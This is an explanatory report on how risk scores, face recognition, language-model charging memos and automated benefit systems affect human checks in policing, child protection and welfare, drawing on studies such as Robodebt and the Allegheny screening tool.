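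The product seems to have changed too, since Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has a section on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". A stored draft helps a defendant only if a lawyer compares it with the final version, and many defendants plead guilty before anyone has spent much time on their files. Adams points out that the California law also leaves the vendor's instructions hidden.

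### A face match and the lineup that follows

A face recognition match and a witness identification can look like two pieces of evidence when both come from the same video. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. He had not been there. The state police had run a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driver's license photo of Williams. A detective showed a security contractor a six-photo lineup that included it, and she picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same video. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved the arrest, and Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

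The contractor's choice in the lineup showed that Williams resembled the man in the video, which the face match had already suggested, but it looked like confirmation to anyone reading the file. The software had searched a large database for faces that resembled the thief's, so a person comparing the six photos with the video was likely to choose Williams whether or not he was guilty. If he had looked no more like the thief than the other five men did, a random guess would have picked him one time in six. After a search for lookalikes, the chance was probably much higher. Evidence of where he was on the day of the theft would have been an independent check on the match.

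Criminal Legal News' *AI generated police reports must have guardrails* notes that companies selling face recognition insist a match is only a lead, not an identification. Detroit's detective took a further step after the match, but that step depended on the match. Under the city's 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match or a photo lineup that directly follows one. A single case cannot show how often such errors happen, or how often a match leads police to the right person.

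### A steady tilt toward prosecution

By 2025, some prosecutors were also using language models to draft charging documents and summarize arrest reports, and companies were selling tools that they said would produce a first draft of the charges. The district attorney's office in Montgomery County, Texas, had assigned experienced prosecutors to explore uses and develop safeguards.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested what a model might recommend to such an office. They collected 20 real police reports from Seattle, Buffalo and Oklahoma City about arrests for shoplifting and drug offenses. For each report, they wrote a second version with a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency; four were moderate problems with the evidence that might create reasonable doubt; and eight were severe, such as a clearly unconstitutional search or a mistaken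 identity. Every report appeared with 30 different names for the suspect, half typical of Black men and half of white men, and also stated his race.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to assist either a prosecutor or a defense lawyer, using a short and a detailed prompt for each role. The detailed prosecutor's prompt told the model to consider limited resources and the option of diversion, a program that lets a defendant avoid ordinary prosecution. Each time, the model wrote a memo and gave a score out of 100, with anything above 50 favoring prosecution. Because the model's answers vary, the researchers repeated every request 30 times. With 20 reports in two versions, 30 names and four prompts, this produced about 144,000 memos.

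They had expected to find racial bias, but the suspect's race changed the average score by less than half a point. What they found was a tilt toward prosecution in almost every condition. Their regression estimates imply roughly these average scores:

| Prompt | No planted flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, detailed | 74 | 68 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 74 | 49 |
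| Defense, short | 85 | 83 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 60 |

A moderate flaw lowered the score by only about 1 to 6 points. The average fell below 50 only when the flaw was severe and the prompt was detailed. Hurried prosecutors are more likely to write short prompts. In one report, police stopped a man just for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found crack cocaine. The model recommended prosecution because of the seriousness of the offense and did not mention that the search was probably illegal. For someone accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods, the average score was 71.

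Even when a memo mentioned a legal problem, the model recommended prosecution 36% of the time. That figure is rough because the researchers identified these memos by keywords such as "unconstitutional" and "weak", which would miss a memo that only called a search "unlawful".

Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the tilt comes from the text these models are trained on. Charging documents assert guilt, police press releases give the police account, and cases that prosecutors drop leave little text.

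The planted flaws are the best evidence of a tilt because a competent lawyer should notice them. The high scores for the original reports are harder to interpret because human prosecutors did not score the same cases, and many might have filed charges too. The defense prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there could be a realistic forecast rather than a failure to take the client's side.

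The study also did not measure human decisions, so it does not show whether a prosecutor would follow the memo, as one would expect from automation bias, or disregard it. Pulvino and colleagues worry that such tools could weaken corrections like the discount for old convictions that Shaffer found in North Carolina. Their experiment could not test this because the police reports did not include a criminal history.

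### Would a newer model do better?

All of the memos came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that is now several generations old. Research on later models gives some reason to expect better legal analysis. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained GPT-4.1 on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had reviewed. Working from the officers' narratives, the model identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy. It was right 95% of the time on the 85% of cases where it was most confident, which implies an accuracy of only a little over 60% on the rest. An office could have a lawyer read those uncertain cases. Used this way, a model could raise a busy prosecutor's catch rate by pointing out illegal stops she would have missed.

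That model was trained specially for one task, and the general-purpose tools that prosecutors buy may not perform as well. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's judgments of criminal cases. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, but better prompts did not reliably remove it. Pulvino and colleagues raise the possibility that a model sensitive enough to notice subtle legal problems may also respond more to a suspect's name. Neither study repeated Pulvino and colleagues' test on a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the tilt remains.

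Better legal reasoning would not help Hale, because the mistake in his report is factual and the arrest it describes looks lawful.

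## Do risk scores weaken the checks in child protection?

Where researchers have studied them, risk scores have not stopped child protection workers from correcting errors, and two randomized trials suggest the scores help. But most of this evidence concerns the first decision in the process, and much of it comes from staff who learned the job without scores. Later checks also don't always help. In Michigan, investigators add most of the racial disparity in foster care.

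### From the hotline to the court

The process starts when someone, often a teacher or a police officer, calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. In Michigan, a screener spends about 15 minutes on the call, then either closes the matter or "screens in" the report and sends it to an investigator. Michigan screens in about 60% of calls. The investigator visits the family, interviews people who know the child, and has 30 days to decide whether the evidence supports the allegation. In about three-quarters of cases it does not, and the investigation ends. In the rest, the investigator decides whether the child should go into foster care. Removing a child generally also requires a court order.

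Screeners rarely learn how their cases turned out, so a screener who keeps making the same mistake won't discover it through her routine work.

### Investigators widen the gap

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, followed more than 200,000 Michigan allegations from 2008 to 2019 through the first two stages. They compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home, which they measured by whether the agency would investigate the family again within six months.

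Nobody can observe that outcome for a child who has gone into foster care. Michigan assigns screeners and investigators to cases almost at random, so Baron and colleagues could estimate the outcome by extrapolating toward workers who leave nearly every child at home. Angelova and her co-authors did the same with lenient bail judges.

| Decision | Additional rate for Black children | Relative increase |
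|---|---|---|
| Sending a call to investigation | 5 points | 8% |
| Foster care, among investigated children | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Foster care, among all calls | 1.1 points | 55% |

If investigators had treated alike all the children they received, the 8% gap from screening would have led to a foster care gap of roughly 8%. The actual gap was 55%. The researchers calculate that screeners account for 13% to 19% of the 55% gap and investigators for the rest.

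Investigators see nearly everything the screener saw, have more evidence, and work over weeks instead of minutes, but they did not offset the earlier disparity. The 22-question risk assessment that Michigan investigators fill in did not prevent the problem either. Many of its questions are subjective, and ethnographers have found that investigators often adjust their answers to fit what they already think.

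Michigan's racial disparity in foster care placement is concentrated among children who would face further maltreatment at home. In that group, 8.5% of calls about Black children led to foster care, compared with 4.5% of calls about white children. Among children without that risk, the gap was small and statistically insignificant. Earlier research in Michigan found that at-risk children of both races did better in foster care, so the state may be leaving too many white children in danger rather than removing too many Black children. In these high-risk cases, investigators were less likely to remove children of their own race, and most investigators are white.

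The measure of risk has a weakness similar to rearrest's. If neighbors and teachers report Black families more readily, the extra reporting will make some Black children seem to be at high risk. The results held up with other measures, though several of those also depend on contact with the agency.

These averages don't show how often investigators fix a factual mistake in a hotline report. Investigators close most cases without substantiating the allegation, so they probably clear many families whom a caller misjudged. On race, however, discretion at the later stage does more harm than good in Michigan, and it may elsewhere too. Baron and colleagues found, using more limited national data, that the disparity in high-risk cases is typically at least as large in other states.

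### A fair algorithm with an unfair caseload

An algorithm that advises investigators assesses only the cases that screeners send on. Suppose there are 100 Black and 100 white children at the same risk, and screeners send on 65 of the Black children and 60 of the white children. If the algorithm recommends foster care for 10% of the referred children in each group, it will treat the groups equally at that stage. But it will recommend removing 6.5 Black children for every 6 white children, so the 8% gap from screening will remain.

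In a companion paper, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) simulated using an algorithm to close the gap in Michigan. Lowering the risk threshold for placing white children by about 4% eliminated the disparity among investigated children, but eliminating it among all reported children required lowering the threshold by another 2%. An agency that tested such a tool only on investigated cases would wrongly conclude that the 4% adjustment was enough.

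The policy is hypothetical, and its use of different thresholds for different races raises the same legal and moral objections as a racial discount in sentencing. But the calculation shows that an algorithm can carry forward a bias that isn't visible in the cases it handles.

The agency's records can also hide some of the bias. The researchers matched them to school records and found that investigators had recorded a different race from the one families reported for about 9% of white children and 11% of Black children. These errors conceal about 24% of the unwarranted disparity in investigators' placement decisions.

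### How the Allegheny tool works

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving hotline screeners a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool was the first automated predictive model to assist decisions in child protection. The score runs from 1 to 20. The tool calculates it from records the county already holds, including past child welfare cases, jail and court records, and use of behavioral health services, but does not use race.

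The first version predicted the chance that someone would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The tool displayed the highest score for any child in the household on either measure.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes when the risk score enters the decision. A caseworker gathers information, assesses the family and recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the risk-scoring tool. A supervisor receives her report and the score and makes the final decision. Unlike Daniel Hale's prosecutor, the caseworker therefore forms a view before she sees the score.

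In most cases the score is only a prediction. But if a child's score for predicted risk of foster care reaches 18, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve closing the case. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations whatever the score, so the tool matters mainly in cases of suspected neglect.

The foster care prediction could bring bias from later decisions into screening. Investigators and courts decide which children enter foster care, so the model learns from their decisions. If investigators in Pittsburgh treat families as those in Michigan do, the model will learn that pattern, and the screener will receive it as an estimate of risk.

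### When the tool showed the wrong score

Soon after the launch, a technical fault let researchers see whether workers would follow a bad score. Some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen in 10,946 cases from August 2016 to December 2017.

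Only 22% of the displayed scores were exactly right, but most errors were small. About 10% of scores were off by more than five points. The errors had a larger effect on the flag for mandatory investigation, which was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have shown it.

The workers investigated these cases at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. When the displayed score was too low, they were more likely to investigate than when the same true score was displayed correctly. Those investigations were also more likely to lead to services or to a reopened case, which suggests the workers had good reason to investigate.

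The workers had not ignored the tool. After the launch, they investigated 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. Most of the high-risk cases had fairly high scores even without the flag. Fogliato and colleagues also think the tool may have prompted workers to pay more attention to family history in general.

The test is weaker than a randomized trial because the errors in the scores were not random. Families whose scores were too low may have been more dangerous in ways that a caller made obvious. The data are more useful for ruling out blind obedience than for measuring how well the workers corrected the tool's errors.

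The results for wrongly added flags are less reassuring. In these 41 cases, workers seemed more likely to investigate, and the investigations were less likely to lead to help for the family. This looks like automation bias, but 41 cases are too few to be sure. The difference may also come from the procedure. A worker can find a missed danger by reading the file, but has to persuade a supervisor before closing a flagged case.

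The fault was easy to catch in one respect, because the correct family history was still in the county's database and workers could open it. If the database itself had contained a false report from years earlier, the score would have matched the file, and neither would have shown the worker that anything was wrong.

### Did the workers or the tool reduce disparities?

Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities, but four years later another team found that the tool had reduced the workers' disparities. Both can be correct because the teams made different comparisons.

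Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical system where the tool decides alone. Their first figures came from data with errors in the children's identification numbers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with a better file from the county. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their hypothetical system investigated the same share of cases as the workers did. They compared cases involving a Black child with all other cases.

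| Share investigated | Black children | White or other children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues: before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues: before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, same overall rate | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

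In both studies, the tool alone produced a much larger gap than the workers did. The tool hardly changed the gap in the workers' decisions.

Workers seem to have narrowed the tool's racial gap by looking at families' current situations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term ten years earlier, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today." This resembles the North Carolina prosecutors' discount for old convictions, but the worker applied it to everyone. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers treated the same score differently by race. The gap was smaller because workers used information that the score did not contain.

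It is unclear whether this made the decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but with the corrected data the workers were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that workers are trying to judge whether a child is in danger now, while the tool predicts events over two years.

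*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the county's decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or almost a third. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 points, though that estimate is less precise.

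Most of the change came from the highest-risk cases, where the default is to investigate and where the screening gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. Before the tool launched, screeners had apparently been closing too many high-risk cases involving white children. Afterward, the share of referrals that screeners closed and that ended in foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The downside was more investigations of high-risk families that did not lead to foster care, although such investigations became less common overall.

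The three studies still reach different conclusions about whether the gap in workers' decisions changed. They cover different years, and Stapleton and colleagues count children where the others count referrals. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate for flagged cases is in the same direction as Rittenhouse's but is too imprecise to confirm it. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, while the improvement in high-risk cases lasted. Rittenhouse's coauthors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool for the county and disclose a financial interest in a data analytics company. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but their study compares decisions with earlier practice, which is the relevant comparison for judging what the tool changed.

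Most plausibly, the tool and the workers corrected each other in different cases. The default made screeners look at high-risk white children they had been passing over. Elsewhere, the workers' judgment kept the tool from sending investigators to many more Black families. A county that gave up either the default or the workers' judgment would probably lose a useful check.

Among 29 screeners who worked both before and after the launch, the racial gaps in their decisions also varied much less afterward, and several who had shown large gaps no longer did. Some of the lost variation may have been useful, as it was in North Carolina, where some prosecutors narrowed disparities. But the average gap in Allegheny County also fell, so the tool does not seem to have removed more good discretion than bad.

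### A trial that measured injuries

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) provide stronger evidence because they randomized access to a risk score and measured harm with hospital records. Most other studies in this field use outcomes that the agency itself decides, such as foster care placement.

The trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about six workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

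Access to the score changed which families the teams investigated but not the share they investigated, which was about 30%. Children in the group without scores later averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries. With scores, the average was 0.06 lower, a fall of 29% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 51%). The chance that a child would be among the 1% with the worst hospital record fell from 1.6% to about 0.5%.

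The injury figures cover the 3,431 children reported during the trial's first year. Grimon and Mills chose this group after registering their plan, so that injuries would have time to appear, but they report that the main result also holds for the full sample. Visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which makes it less likely that families with scores were simply avoiding hospitals.

The trial's results on race need more caution because the records identify only about 170 children (3.6%) as Black and are missing race for 29%. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children at a higher rate than other low-risk children, but with it the rates were about the same.

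### Why workers looked beyond the score

In Colorado, the teams' notes suggest that they still read the file when they had a score, but paid more attention to the new allegation, the other children in the household, and which adult had custody. The score helped mostly in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

The score summarized the family's past and did not include the new allegation. Workers could look up almost everything it used, but piecing together a long history takes effort, and they had only minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score reduced that effort and left workers more attention for the caller's account. The teams did not spend significantly less time on each case, so they seem to have used their time differently.

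Training probably helped too. Before the trial, workers learned what the score covered and practiced with cases that could not be decided from the score alone. In one, a child has no history with the agency, so the score would be low, but the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. In another, a long history would produce a high score, but the caller describes nothing that meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Workers who know that the score omits the allegation have a reason to examine the allegation themselves, and are less likely to count the same evidence twice, which is the mistake Amin and colleagues modeled.

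Grimon and Mills also offer a model of how a score can reduce bias even though it says nothing about race. A worker receives a noisy impression of a child's risk, m, and has a belief about the average risk in the child's group, α. Her best estimate is

(1 − γ)α + γm

where γ is the reliability of her impression. It equals the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. When her impression is unreliable, she leans on what she believes about the group.

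Suppose Black children's average risk is 10 on some scale but a worker believes it is 14. If the noise has the same variance as true risk, γ is 0.5, and her mistaken belief adds 2 points to her estimate for every Black child. If a score reduces the noise variance to a quarter of the variance of true risk, γ rises to 0.8, and the same belief adds only 0.8 points because she relies on it less. This holds only if the score itself is not biased in the same direction, since otherwise m would be wrong too.

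The Colorado workers were also correcting the tool. Grimon and Mills estimated that following the score alone would have created disparities for Hispanic and low-income children that the workers avoided. The workers could identify children with high scores who were in little danger, so the researchers doubt that a rule requiring investigation above some score would have helped. That conflicts with the Allegheny result, where a default of this kind produced most of the reduction in disparities. The Allegheny score draws on more types of records, and the county's screeners may have been missing more high-risk children to begin with, so a default that helped there could hinder workers elsewhere.

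### A second trial, one stage later

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) tested a risk score during investigations. The researchers randomized whether supervisors received the score along with the usual records for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

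This is encouraging because investigators were the main source of disparity in Michigan, and because a supervisor is well placed to catch what an investigator missed. The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than the fall in injuries in Colorado. A child who has left home is less likely to be named in a new report about that home, so the extra placements could have directly caused some of the decline, whether or not they were justified.

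In both trials, people with a score appear to have made better decisions on average than people without one. This is more favorable than the findings on bail, where most of judges' overrides made predictions worse. But neither trial randomized access to the score at more than one stage, so they can't show whether a shared score would make the screener and the investigator miss the same children.

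### Investigators and courts usually don't see the score

Allegheny County shows the score only to the people who screen calls. Investigators and caseworkers can't access it, and the court doesn't receive it. Investigators and caseworkers also work in regional offices and have little contact with screeners. An investigator who visits a family with a score of 19 knows the screener thought the case worth a visit, but she doesn't know the score.

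The Colorado county also used the score only at the screening stage. Investigators could have learned it from the team's notes or by sitting in on the meeting, but Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator using it and found no marked change in how investigators behaved.

These tools therefore leave the later checks largely independent, so shared advice has little chance to cause harm. The score can still affect later stages by changing which families reach them. That is how racial disparities in removals could fall in Allegheny County even though no investigator saw a score. Because the later checks stayed largely independent, the good results from these counties don't support giving the same score to everyone in the chain.

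Courts are the least studied stage. The Michigan research treats the investigator's decision to place a child as the outcome, and the studies in Pennsylvania and Colorado follow what happened to the child. None of them measures how often judges reject investigators' mistaken removals.

### When experienced screeners leave

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers caught the faulty scores partly because many had learned the job without a score. They knew how to search the county's records and what a worrying history looked like. The researchers could not tell from their data whether people hired after the scores were introduced would do as well.

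If newer workers do follow the score more closely than their senior colleagues, an office could catch fewer of the tool's errors over time without anyone changing how they work. Suppose experienced screeners catch 60% of the errors, people who train with the tool catch 30%, and a fifth of the staff leave each year. The office would catch 49% of the errors after two years and 40% after five. The study of the faulty scores ended 17 months after the launch, before most of such a decline would have happened. The Colorado trial has the same limitation, because it began when the tool was new to the county and lasted 17 months.

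The decline may be less steep than this. New screeners learn from experienced ones, especially where teams discuss each case, and they still have to speak to callers and read records. In Allegheny County, they also make a recommendation before they run the tool, which gives them practice in judging a case without it.

A tool's influence can also weaken over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose software could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they found that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and shifted some families to a less intrusive form of inquiry. Both effects were strongest in the first months and then faded. Staff there seem to have returned to their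 old routines instead of growing dependent on the score.

That finding is evidence against a general increase in deference to the scores, but workers could still be losing skill. An office as a whole can give less weight to a score while its newest members still rely on it in the cases they find hardest, which are the cases where the Colorado workers gained most from having one.

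## What happens when benefit agencies automate the caseworker's check?

The child protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado saw a score and could still use their own judgment. Some benefit agencies have gone further and let decisions take effect before anyone has read the file. Most of these systems were not AI. Australia's Robodebt, the best-known failure, divided a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights in a year.

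### Advising, burdening and removing

Agencies use "automation" for three different changes. An agency can give caseworkers computed advice that they are free to reject. It can make the advice harder to reject, for example by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's signature. Or it can remove the caseworker's check, either by replacing the caseworker or by making the computed result binding.

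When an automated system only advises a caseworker, she can fix a mistake she notices. If the agency makes overriding the system harder for her, she can still fix it. Once the agency has removed her check, the mistake stands unless the client appeals.

| Case | What happened to the caseworker's check | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Removed from most debt decisions | Data matching and an average |
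| Indiana welfare | Local caseworkers removed | Online forms, call centers and strict paperwork rules |
| Polish job centers | Departures burdened | Points score |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Advised on which claims to check | Risk model that learned from past cases, alongside ordinary investigations |
| Australian aged care | Removed, though a person still does the assessment | Assessment algorithm |
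| Australian disability budgets, from 2027 | Mostly removed for the amount of money | Fixed budget rules |

### How Robodebt worked

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned. For years the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the incomes that employers had given the tax office. Each year compliance officers took about 20,000 of the mismatches most likely to involve an overpayment, read the files, and asked for more information before deciding whether the person owed anything.

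Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. The department now sent each mismatch to the recipient, who had to explain it, sometimes for earnings as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. If recipients did not supply the details, the software spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and used those averages to calculate a debt. The department could send debt collectors after people who didn't respond, or take their tax refunds.

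Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar above A$200 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A student with no earnings receives the full amount for the first half of the tax year, then leaves the benefit, starts a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. She was entitled to every payment. But the software spreads her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives her A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. At that income she should have received only A$100 a fortnight, so the software bills her for 13 overpayments of A$400, or A$5,200. An officer could have found the error by phoning her and asking when the job started.

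Students were especially exposed to averaging errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explained in Austaxpolicy. He analyzed the department's data for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. In 2023, the commission concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more.

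### Why the correction took four years

Some officials saw the problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Social Services warned early in 2015 that averaging might require a change in the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that February mentioning the possibility. But the proposal that later reached Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, so Cabinet lacked information that officials had at an earlier stage. The Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

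Later warnings also failed. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes an email that an employee named Taylor sent to the head of the Department of Human Services in February 2017. She feared her boss was being misled, and wrote there had been "a very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. That month, data scientists at the national science agency began checking the accuracy of the tax office's data. Their report was of little use because someone had accidentally given them faulty data.

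Under the automated process, recipients had to disprove a debt that an officer would previously have had to establish. They were best placed to prove what they had earned, but many no longer had their payslips, and the letters did not explain the calculation well enough for them to find its errors.

People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision settled only its own case, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department could have challenged them at the second tier, which did publish its decisions, but it accepted its losses and kept averaging other people's income.

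An appeal body that decides nearly every case correctly will still correct few errors if few people appeal. If 1 in 20 people with a false debt appealed and the tribunal canceled every one of those debts, its catch rate would be 5%. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. That concession applied to the method, so the department could no longer treat each defeat as an isolated case.

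### Indiana's lost caseworkers

Unlike Robodebt, Indiana's welfare automation has a comparison group. In 2006, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the help caseworkers provided. The change covered SNAP (food assistance), TANF (cash assistance for families) and Medicaid (health coverage).

People who had dealt with a local caseworker now applied and renewed online or by phone. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the new burdens, including zero tolerance for errors, a requirement to resubmit every eligibility document, and long waits at call centers. A caseworker who found an unsigned form could ask the client to sign it, but under a zero-tolerance rule the missing signature could end the benefit. Most of the errors were the clients' own paperwork mistakes, which someone later in the process had previously helped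 them fix.

IBM's system was introduced in stages and reached only two-thirds of Indiana's counties. Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023) therefore compares enrollment in counties with and without the system, using linked records for nearly 3 million recipients. One year after automation, enrollment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid. It fell more in poorer counties and in those that automated earlier.

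The programs differed mainly because renewing was harder in some than in others. Small losses at each renewal accumulate. Suppose 5% of eligible people make a paperwork mistake each time they renew, and a caseworker keeps four-fifths of them from losing their benefits. After four renewals, about 4% have lost their benefits, compared with about 19% if there were no caseworker.

Wu and Meyer also found that the people automation screened out at application were less needy than average, while those it screened out at renewal were needier. A state that looked only at new applicants might have concluded that the extra effort was discouraging people who could manage without help. The losses among existing recipients are much harder to defend, since needier people are more likely to be eligible. The fall in Medicaid enrollment largely persisted even after the state abandoned the system.

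The Indiana study is the strongest evidence in the benefits field that removing caseworkers can cause harm, but it can't isolate their role because the state changed the staff, the phone service and the paperwork rules together. Wu also points out that people usually see automation as an improvement on face-to-face administration, and that it adds burdens when agencies run it badly. A well-staffed call center with authority to fix small mistakes might have done far less damage.

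### Why Polish counselors kept the computed category

Polish job centers kept their counselors but used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019 to divide unemployed people into three categories, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska describe in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The category determined which kinds of help a person could receive. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, 2% of people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

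The tool was a points score, with no machine learning. A counselor interviewed the person and entered answers from fixed lists. The question about what was mainly keeping the person out of work, for example, had 22 possible answers. The software then added up the points and assigned the category.

Counselors could change the category, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon examined statistics from 100 labor offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. Counselors had little time to question a result, worried about how their supervisors would react, and often believed the computer was more objective than they were. The first two reasons make it harder to depart from the advice. The third is closer to automation bias, although trusting a tool is not necessarily a mistake.

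The override rate may understate how much discretion the counselors had. People described their situations in their own words, and the counselor decided which of the fixed answers fitted best. A counselor who thought someone needed more help could choose the answers accordingly, without recording an override. The ministry was also worried that unemployed people would manipulate the score. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, it advised counselors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices from them. That made the score harder to manipulate, but it also prevented people from pointing out that the counselor had chosen the wrong answer. Panoptykon called for a right to appeal the category.

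### Dutch courts and the suspicion of fraud

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal, but for years the courts did not correct the main error. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits, and it often reclaimed a whole year's money over a small mistake or a missing document. From 2013, it used a risk model to choose some applications for civil servants to check, without telling them why the model had chosen those applications. In other cases, no model was involved, and investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped payments to the families who used it.

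When parents went to court, the judges shared the authority's view that the law required full repayment after any failure to meet the conditions. Some lower courts ruled for parents, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, overturned those rulings, much as ICE supervisors overruled officers who wanted to release someone. The Council changed its interpretation only in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had held to the strict line for too long. The judges had not seen advice from a common algorithm, but a shared reading of the law was enough to make successive reviewers miss the same errors.

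### Australia prepares to compute disability budgets

The next large test will be Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 760,000 people. Officials currently consider which supports each person needs. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing that described a process in which a computer program would generate each person's support plan and staff would have no discretion to amend it.

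The government originally planned to start in mid-2026. Adults will now begin moving to the new system in April 2027, and the transfer should finish by December 2030, according to *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), an August consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. An assessor from the agency will interview each participant using a modified version of I-CAN, which rates support needs in 12 areas of life. The assessor will also ask about matters such as housing and help from family, and complete more detailed assessments where necessary. Fixed rules will then turn the results into a budget, using quotes, standard amounts or estimated hours of support. A second official, the delegate, will check that the report is complete and follows the rules, and review the budget before approving the plan.

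Unlike Robodebt, this process includes a conversation with every participant, and the assessor's judgment shapes the answers. But nobody in the agency appears to have the power to decide that the budget is too low when the answers are correct. An agency spokesperson said I-CAN was not an automated system because trained assessors would use it. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, reply that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

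Appeals are similarly limited. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) explains that internal reviewers and the Administrative Review Tribunal can check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget rules correctly. They can also arrange a new assessment, which may raise or lower the result.

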